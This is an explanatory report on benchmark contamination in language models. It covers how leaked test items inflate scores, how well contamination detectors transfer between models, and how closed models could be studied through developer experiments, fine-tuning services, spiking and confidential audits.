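A value of g measured on a small open model could be badly wrong for a much larger commercial one. In the pretraining experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies removed about 10% of errors in the smallest model and 32% in the largest. In the experiment with semantic duplicates of murder mysteries, g was fairly similar across the three models after ten passes: 36% for Olmo 3, 33% for Qwen3 and 41% for Qwen3.5. But those models were also similar in size and had the same fine-tuning.

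A high score doesn't prove that inflation is small, either. Suppose a closed model scores 96%. It might have scored 95% without exposure to the benchmark, in which case the inflation is 1 point. But if the whole benchmark leaked and the model learned the answers to 90% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, it would have scored only 60% without exposure, and the inflation is 36 points. To tell these cases apart, we need the model's results on questions it has not seen.

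A model that reasons at length before answering can solve more questions it has not seen, so a leak of the benchmark may raise its score by less. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark without recalling answers, and has memorized the answers to half of the rest. The leak adds 30 points to its score. If longer reasoning lets it solve 90% and it still remembers half of the remaining answers, the leak adds only 5 points.

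This calculation assumes that memorization works equally well on the remaining questions, which may be wrong. Some questions that a strong model fails have a mistake in the answer key or, as with SWE-bench Verified, a flawed test. A leaked answer helps with those questions even though better reasoning does little. Longer reasoning might also help a model reconstruct an answer it has only partly memorized. The Qwen2.5 experiment above used training examples with written-out reasoning, and the model still gained 10.8 points, so reasoning does not by itself remove the effect of contamination.

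A small inflation can still matter when companies compare leading models, if the test is large enough. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.2 points is between two and three questions. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.5 points for a model that scores 95%. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error at the same score is only about 0.2 points, and a lead of 1.2 points would look convincing.

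### Do contamination detectors transfer?

A detector that works on one open model may fail on another, so success on an open model is not enough reason to trust it on a closed one. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detectors on 25 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. As mentioned earlier, only 201 of the study's 335 verdicts were correct.

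The first detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model wasn't trained on. It combines several familiarity scores and tests whether the suspect questions look more familiar on average. The second, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses another language model to write substitutes when no such questions are available. The third, CoDeC, checks whether an extra example from the same benchmark lowers the model's confidence.

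Adding up the correct verdicts in each setting gives these totals:

| What the researchers tested | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, research models with known pretraining data | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
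| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Inconclusive CoDeC scores do not count as correct. CoDeC flagged every set of documents in the Pythia test, including those the models had not trained on, because the seen and unseen documents came from the same sources.

LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia but less well on OLMo 2, whose post-training included the practice questions for GSM8K. It correctly flagged those questions, but it also flagged the ones for MMLU and for DROP, a reading test, though neither set was in the documented training data. The researchers had compared each benchmark's practice questions with its test questions, and they suspect that the two sets differ in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference answered "not trained on this" in nearly every OLMo 2 case and missed two of the three real exposures. Always giving that answer would have been right in 15 of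 the 18 cases.

The ground truth for this test may also contain errors. Zarzecki and colleagues treat MMLU as entirely absent from OLMo 2's training data, but Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions there word for word.

Zarzecki and colleagues also applied two of the detectors to Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, which come from large companies that have not fully disclosed their training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's practice questions in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families but not in Gemma 3. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably was not trained on them, but this is weak evidence because the method had missed real exposure in several medical models. All three families have open weights, so the study did not test any closed-weight model.

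Detectors may also do worse when benchmark problems leaked into the training data naturally than when researchers added them by fine-tuning, as they often do to develop detectors. In a diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested detectors on 100 mathematics problems. Half appeared word for word, with solutions, in OpenWebMath, a public dataset. The other half were Mathis's own or came from sources such as printed German textbooks and posts written after the models were trained. Four open-weight models had been trained on OpenWebMath, so Mathis knew which problems they had seen.

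Mathis tuned six types of detector on 70 of the problems and tested them on the other 30. Across the four models, the best detector, Min-K%, was right 56% of the time (95% interval: 48% to 64%), when guessing would give 50%. Combining the detectors by majority vote didn't help.

Mathis suggests that contamination is harder to detect when it comes from a few incidental copies in pretraining than when it comes from fine-tuning. This is plausible. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had an AUC of only 0.54 for items seen once and 0.52 for items seen twice, when guessing gives 0.5. But the thesis does not establish the claim, because Mathis did not fine-tune any models for comparison, and 30 test problems are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect leaks.

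The thesis also compared the models' accuracy on the two sets of problems. The open models scored 6 to 12 points higher on the problems they had seen, averaging 28% against 20%. The difference appeared only on the easier problems, since the models solved almost none of the hard ones. GPT-4o, the one commercial model, scored 64% on the first set and 56% on the second. Its 8-point gap matches the open models' average, but GPT-4o could have seen the first set too, or that set could have been slightly easier. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and GPT-4o's amounts to only four problems.

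A further difficulty is that a detector's sensitivity depends on the model. Rearranging the rough formula from Shihab and colleagues gives the smallest contaminated share of a benchmark that an audit should usually detect:

**smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √n)**

Suppose an auditor checks n = 1,000 questions, and e, which measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items, was 0.5 on an open model. If e is also 0.5 on the commercial model, the audit should usually detect a leak of 16% of the benchmark or more. But if e is only 0.1, the leak would have to cover at least 79%. An auditor who assumed 0.5 would then greatly overestimate how much a negative result rules out.

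Xiao and Cheng's rewording test has a similar problem, because it compares each model with the clean Llama 2 it came from, and outsiders have no clean version of a closed model. The test flagged between 62% and 86% of the models in most of the contaminated groups, and none of the models trained only on official practice questions. Without the comparison, though, the drop on reworded HellaSwag questions described earlier would have looked like widespread contamination.

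### Do open models fall further behind on private tests?

Researchers can look for contamination without training anything by using private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. Ihle (2026) analyzed 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models are 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach the same score.

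One explanation is that developers of open models filter out fewer public test questions, or train more deliberately for public tests. If so, leaks have helped open models more than closed ones, and experiments based on typical open-model data may exaggerate the problem in commercial models. But the comparison can't show how much of a closed model's score comes from contamination, because the gap between the two groups would be the same if leaks had moved both forward by the same number of months on public tests.

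The private benchmarks may also test skills on which closed models have a larger lead. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. It also reports that open models are unexpectedly strong on many tests but very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two of the private benchmarks, which present unfamiliar kinds of problem. The gap between open and closed models can differ between subjects for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, while its *open weights vs closed weights models* earlier estimated 3 months on an index of general capability.

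The way people run private tests may also widen the gap. To keep the questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions occasionally perform worse than the originals. Some private questions also reach the companies that make closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and companies receive ARC-AGI questions through their interfaces when their models take the test. Any advantage from this would go to closed models and make open ones look further behind.

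A second study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the highest level anyone has reached and too close together for the benchmark to separate them. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. The strongest predictors were a benchmark's age and number of questions, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated.

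Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. This advice is reasonable because models can get better at a test without having seen its questions, but whether leaks inflate scores is a separate question.

Their measure of saturation can't detect inflation, as its formula shows:

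**saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference**

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. With the researchers' adjustment for test size, the standard error is about 4 points and saturation is 0.78, which they class as high. If a leak adds 5 points to each of the top five scores, the difference is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.8 because scores near 100% vary less. The leak therefore lowers measured saturation to 0.59, which they class as moderate. A leak that helped only the fifth-best model could raise it instead.

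The two studies are compatible. Open models can be further behind on private tests while the top few models, most of which may be closed, have nearly equal scores on public and private tests alike.

### Answers found during the test

A commercial model with web access can look up an answer that was never in its training data. *Search time Contamination*, a paper from Scale AI, uses the term in its title for cases where a search returns clues to the answer that come from the benchmark itself. Experiments that contaminate training data can't measure how often this happens or how much it raises a score.

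Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied search-time contamination on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system from Alibaba that searches the web and reads pages before it answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Tongyi found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. They also tested a commercial system, Google's Gemini Deep Research, on 100 questions from another exam benchmark, MedQA. For 60 of them, Gemini visited a page containing both the question and the answer.

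Finding an answer online does not always change the score, since the system may have known it already. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding answers online changed the score by at most 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They tested only 149 questions, so 4% is about six.

Their estimates compare questions for which the search returned benchmark material with questions for which it did not, on the assumption that the two groups are equally difficult. The MedQA results suggest that they are not. Tongyi answered 88.0% of questions correctly when its search results included links to benchmark material, and 92.8% when they did not. It is more likely that the system searched more on harder questions, and so came across more of this material, than that the links made its answers worse.

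Web access would also interfere with a training experiment. If the clean and contaminated copies could both search during the test, the clean copy could look up answers that the other had memorized. Their scores would move closer together, and researchers would underestimate the effect of exposure. They therefore need to test both copies without web access.

The same confusion affects comparisons of finished products. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes exposure in training from answers retrieved during the test and from leaks through the software that runs it. It also compared how well models identified the relevant files in benchmark tasks and in similar public tasks outside the benchmark. The models did better on the benchmark in every main comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not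 have shown that training data was the cause.

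## How could closed models be studied directly?

To find out how much contamination raised a closed model's score, researchers would have to experiment on that model or search its training data. There are four ways to do at least part of this, and they require different amounts of help from the company that owns the model:

| Route | Who must cooperate | What it would measure | What it would leave hidden |
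|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments by developers | The developer | The effect of a leak that the developer adds or removes | Any results the developer doesn't publish |
| Fine-tuning services | A company that sells the service | The effect of additional exposure at the end of training | What the model had already seen, and exactly how the service trains it |
| Spiking | The developer, before training | The effect of known doses, and an estimate of the uncontaminated score | Reworded leaks, weak leaks and gains on unseen items |
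| Overlap reports and audits | The developer, plus an examiner for an audit | How much of a test is in the training data | How many points it added |

### Experiments by developers

A developer can contaminate its own model on purpose, as outsiders do with substitute models. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, Google describes an experiment with HellaSwag. It fine-tuned two models for 100 steps on website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set and were not in Gemini's pretraining data. It then tested them on a separate part of the benchmark, the validation set:

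| Model | Standard version, ten examples in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 84.7% | 89.6% after fine-tuning |
| Gemini Ultra | 87.8% | 96.0% after fine-tuning |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 92.3% without this fine-tuning |

The Gemini scores are 4.9 and 8.2 points higher after fine-tuning, but the prompts also went from ten examples to one, so these differences don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The true gains may be larger, since GPT-4 did worse with one example than with ten. The extracts matched HellaSwag's training questions, not its test questions, so the experiment is closer to practicing the task than to leaking the answers. Fine-tuning a separate copy for 100 steps on unrelated web pages would have shown how much of the gain came from additional training alone.

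Google concluded that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on what is in the pretraining data. This was also convenient for Google, because Gemini Ultra was 7.5 points behind GPT-4 on the standard test and 3.7 points ahead after fine-tuning.

Singh and colleagues say another Google fine-tuning experiment found significant effects of contamination. It used HumanEval questions rewritten in JSON, a format for storing data.

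Google has long since replaced the models used in these experiments. A developer could now run the fuller experiment described earlier, with clean training after the exposure, on two copies of a current model taken from late in pretraining. This would cost much less than training two models from scratch.

A developer could also measure the effect of its own accidental leaks. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google now filters out test material using semantic similarity and models, in addition to matching word sequences. If Google trained one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, the difference in their scores would show the filters' effect at the amount of leakage that actually occurs. No experiment on a substitute model can show this for Google's data. But the filters may also remove some legitimate practice material, which could account for part of the difference.

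The main weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and a company has little reason to publish a result that makes its scores look inflated.

### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains the model on them and lets the customer use the result without releasing the weights.

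Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, used OpenAI's service to check a recall probe. The probe gives the model a dataset's name and the beginning of an item, and flags the dataset if at least one of ten completions is an exact copy or at least two are near-exact copies.

GPT-3.5 had shown no signs of contamination from the training portions of three datasets, so researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset on 100 examples from its training portion. Every example included the dataset's name, as it might on a web page, and the training used OpenAI's default settings. Each copy then reproduced at least one example exactly. For instance, one item pairs a sentence about twelve of Jupiter's moons with the sentence "Jupiter has twelve moons." Given the first sentence, the original GPT-3.5 produced a long paraphrase of it, while the contaminated copy produced the second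 sentence word for word.

This supports treating an exact copy as a sign of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure the probe misses. For *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu contaminated GPT-3.5 again, this time with 1,000 items from each of two datasets newer than the model. They tried the recall probe on 100 of those items from each dataset, and it recovered only one.

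Their new method, the quiz, worked much better. It shows the model the original item, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these", then asks which one comes from the dataset. Models tend to choose certain positions in a list, so the researchers first run the quiz without any originals. They then place the originals in positions that the model seldom chose.

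On MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, the contaminated GPT-3.5 identified 87 of 100 items it had seen. To allow for lucky choices, the researchers also calculate a lower estimate:

**lower estimate = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)**

Here p₁ is how often the model chooses the position that holds the original, and p₀ is how often it chooses that position when there is no original. With p₁ = 0.87 and p₀ = 0.08, the lower estimate is 86%.

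When only half of the 100 items had been in the training data, the quiz's estimates of the contaminated share were 46% to 49%. They were this accurate partly by luck. The 49% estimate counted 44 of the 50 seen items and 5 of the 50 unseen ones, so the 6 misses and 5 false alarms nearly canceled out.

Neither study measured how much the training raised a benchmark score. A researcher could measure this with the same kind of service by fine-tuning one copy of a commercial model on clean data and another on contaminated data, as in the experiments on open models.

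The opportunity to do this is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and to inactive customers on July 2. Remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, so researchers can no longer count on repeating these experiments on the same model.

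Google Cloud still offers supervised fine-tuning of Gemini models, as well as reinforcement learning and training on human preferences. For some models, customers can save intermediate versions and continue training a model they have already fine-tuned. A researcher could therefore fine-tune a Gemini model on test questions, train it further on clean examples, and check how much of the resulting gain in test score remains.

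Customers don't control everything, however. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three main settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter, and a multiplier applied to Google's recommended learning rate. The default number of passes depends on the size of the dataset, so a researcher would need to set it by hand if the clean and contaminated sets differed in size. Supervised fine-tuning also leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning, so a researcher repeating the murder-mystery experiment would have to write the reasoning into the answers.

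The comparison between the two copies is still valid despite these unknowns, as long as both get the same treatment, but the unknowns limit what it shows. If Gemini had already learned some of the benchmark, additional exposure would add fewer points than a first exposure, as explained earlier for Qwen. Newly written questions avoid this problem, but they would show only how sensitive the model is to a leak at the end of training, not how much past leaks had raised its published scores.

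Researchers could also use a fine-tuning service to help calibrate contamination detectors, by fine-tuning a closed model on new questions and checking how reliably a detector flags them. The result would probably overstate the detector's reliability on leaks in pretraining, which seem harder to detect.

### Spiking: inserting test items at known rates

Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data, which means deliberately inserting some test items and recording how many copies of each they used. The developer can later use these items to estimate what the model would have scored without contamination. The procedure has five steps:

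1. Choose some test items and randomly decide how many copies of each to insert. Some get none.
2. Train the model.
3. Calculate a familiarity score, such as Min-K%++, for each of these items. Fit a curve that converts the score into a probability that an item was in the training data. This is the memorization predictor.
4. Build a correctness predictor, which estimates the probability that the model would have answered an item correctly without exposure. One way is to use another model's confidence in the right answer, calibrated on items that were not inserted.
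5. Apply both predictors to the rest of the benchmark and correct the score.

The random choice in the first step matters because accidental leaks are not random. If easy questions are more likely to leak, a detector may learn to recognize easy questions instead of leaked ones.

The combined estimator uses both predictors:

**corrected score = (1 / n) × Σ [cᵢ × qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ]**

n is the number of items, and cᵢ is the probability that item i was in the training data. qᵢ is the probability that the model would have answered the item correctly without having seen it in training, and yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The formula gives yᵢ most of the weight when an item is probably clean, and shifts the weight to qᵢ as contamination becomes more likely.

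Suppose a test has four questions and the model gets three of them right:

| Question | Actual result (y) | Probability of contamination (c) | Predicted chance of a right answer without exposure (q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 + 0.90 = 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.00 = 0.04 |

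The contributions add up to 1.99, so the corrected score is about 50%, compared with an actual score of 75%.

A simpler correction needs only the memorization predictor. It gives each item a weight of 1 − c, so suspicious items count for less. In the example, the weights add up to 2.1 and the correctly answered items account for 1.2 of that, which gives a score of 57%.

Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on the *Hubble* models, whose clean versions show what the right answer should be. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table shows the typical error in points (the root mean square error):

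| Leaked questions | No correction | Lower weight for suspicious items | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator works very well when leaks are random and moderate or heavy. With only one copy of each question, it makes the score slightly less accurate. The memorization predictor barely detects such weak contamination, with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for 16 copies. Wei and colleagues point out that failing to correct a weak leak does little harm, because the leak hardly raises the score.

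The result for easy questions is more worrying because there is some evidence that they leak more often. The model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway, so the original score was almost right. The correctness predictor underestimated the model's chance of answering them correctly, and the "corrected" score was off by 11 points.

Spiking with about ten inserted examples was enough to calibrate the memorization predictor, because its curve has only two parameters. This figure comes from tests with heavy leaks and examples spread across different doses, and it doesn't apply to the whole combined estimator. The correctness predictor needed several hundred examples before it did as well as simply giving suspicious items less weight.

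Developers may not have to spike every benchmark. Wei and colleagues also calibrated a memorization predictor on inserted Wikipedia passages, which reduced the error for heavily leaked MMLU questions from 13.1 to 5.5 points. Calibrating it on MMLU itself reduced the error to 4.7 points. With 16 copies, however, the predictor calibrated on Wikipedia was slightly worse than no correction.

The method has been tested only on exact duplicates, so it may miss reworded questions. It also does not try to remove gains on unseen items, which Wei and colleagues regard as part of generalization. The corrected score therefore still includes the 10-point gain on unseen murder mysteries, which some readers may consider inflation. The second model, used to predict correct answers, may also be contaminated.

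A developer has to spike the data before training by deliberately adding some test questions, so the method cannot correct the scores of models already on the market. Wei and colleagues cite research in which such insertions did little harm to a model, and they mention Apertus, an open model whose developers inserted text to study memorization.

They suggest that developers release the spiked items so that auditors and researchers can run their own analyses. The items alone would not be enough to repeat the whole correction on a closed model, because familiarity scores usually require log-probabilities for text in the prompt. But outsiders could still measure the exposure effect from the model's answers, by comparing its accuracy on the inserted items with its accuracy on the items that were randomly left out. This would take a lot of questions. With 500 in each group and accuracy around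 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points either way.

### Overlap reports and confidential audits

Developers can also search their training data for test questions and publish what they find. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It flagged 29% of the questions in PIQA, and the model scored 3 points lower on the rest. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading benchmarks, leaving too few for a useful comparison. It also flagged 25% of a German-English translation test, but the matches were mostly news excerpts in one language, without the translations.

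These examples show that an overlap figure can be far too high, but it can also be too low. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers of many prominent models underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their searches missed too much. They found that searches missed relevant leaks when they required matches longer than eight tokens or ignored text that appeared only once in the training data.

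For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three 50-character strings from each item against the training data, in samples of up to 1,000 items per benchmark. It reported an overlap of about 25% for HumanEval and 21% for the reading test DROP. Golchin and Surdeanu used their quiz to estimate about 56% and 43%, and they interpret the difference as contamination that OpenAI missed. They may be right, but the quiz also produces some false alarms, and a model might recognize the original because the versions with synonyms sound less natural.

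Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, describe a public database that had collected 566 reports of contamination, or of its absence, by June 2024. The researchers warn that the entries are hardly comparable because the methods behind them differ so much. Evidence from private training data usually comes from the developer.

Developers could make their reports more useful by publishing results for each question, such as the length of the longest match and how often it appears. Readers could then choose their own threshold and recalculate the score without the suspicious questions. They still wouldn't know the exposure effect, because the remaining questions might be harder or easier than the ones removed.

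A developer could object that this would punish careful companies, since whoever searches hardest will find the most overlap. A standard search method would largely solve that problem. Cost is a weaker objection for any developer that already filters its data, because filtering requires finding the test material anyway.

Copyright is a more serious concern for some benchmarks. If training data overlaps with a test based on news articles, that could suggest the company trained on those articles, whereas overlap with arithmetic problems reveals little about its sources. A company could reduce this risk by publishing only totals or by letting an auditor do the search in confidence.

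An outside auditor could search the training data on the developer's own computers and publish only a few facts, such as the share of each benchmark found, the number of copies and the stage of training in which they appeared. The developer would not have to release its data, and the auditor could also check for private test questions without publishing them. Readers would have to trust that the developer had provided all of its data and that the auditor was independent and competent.

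If the examiner could have the developer train versions of the model with and without the leaked questions, the audit could also measure the exposure effect. Even without those training runs, publishing the dose and the stage of training at which the leak occurred would help researchers who use substitute models, because they could reproduce a real leak instead of guessing what one might look like.
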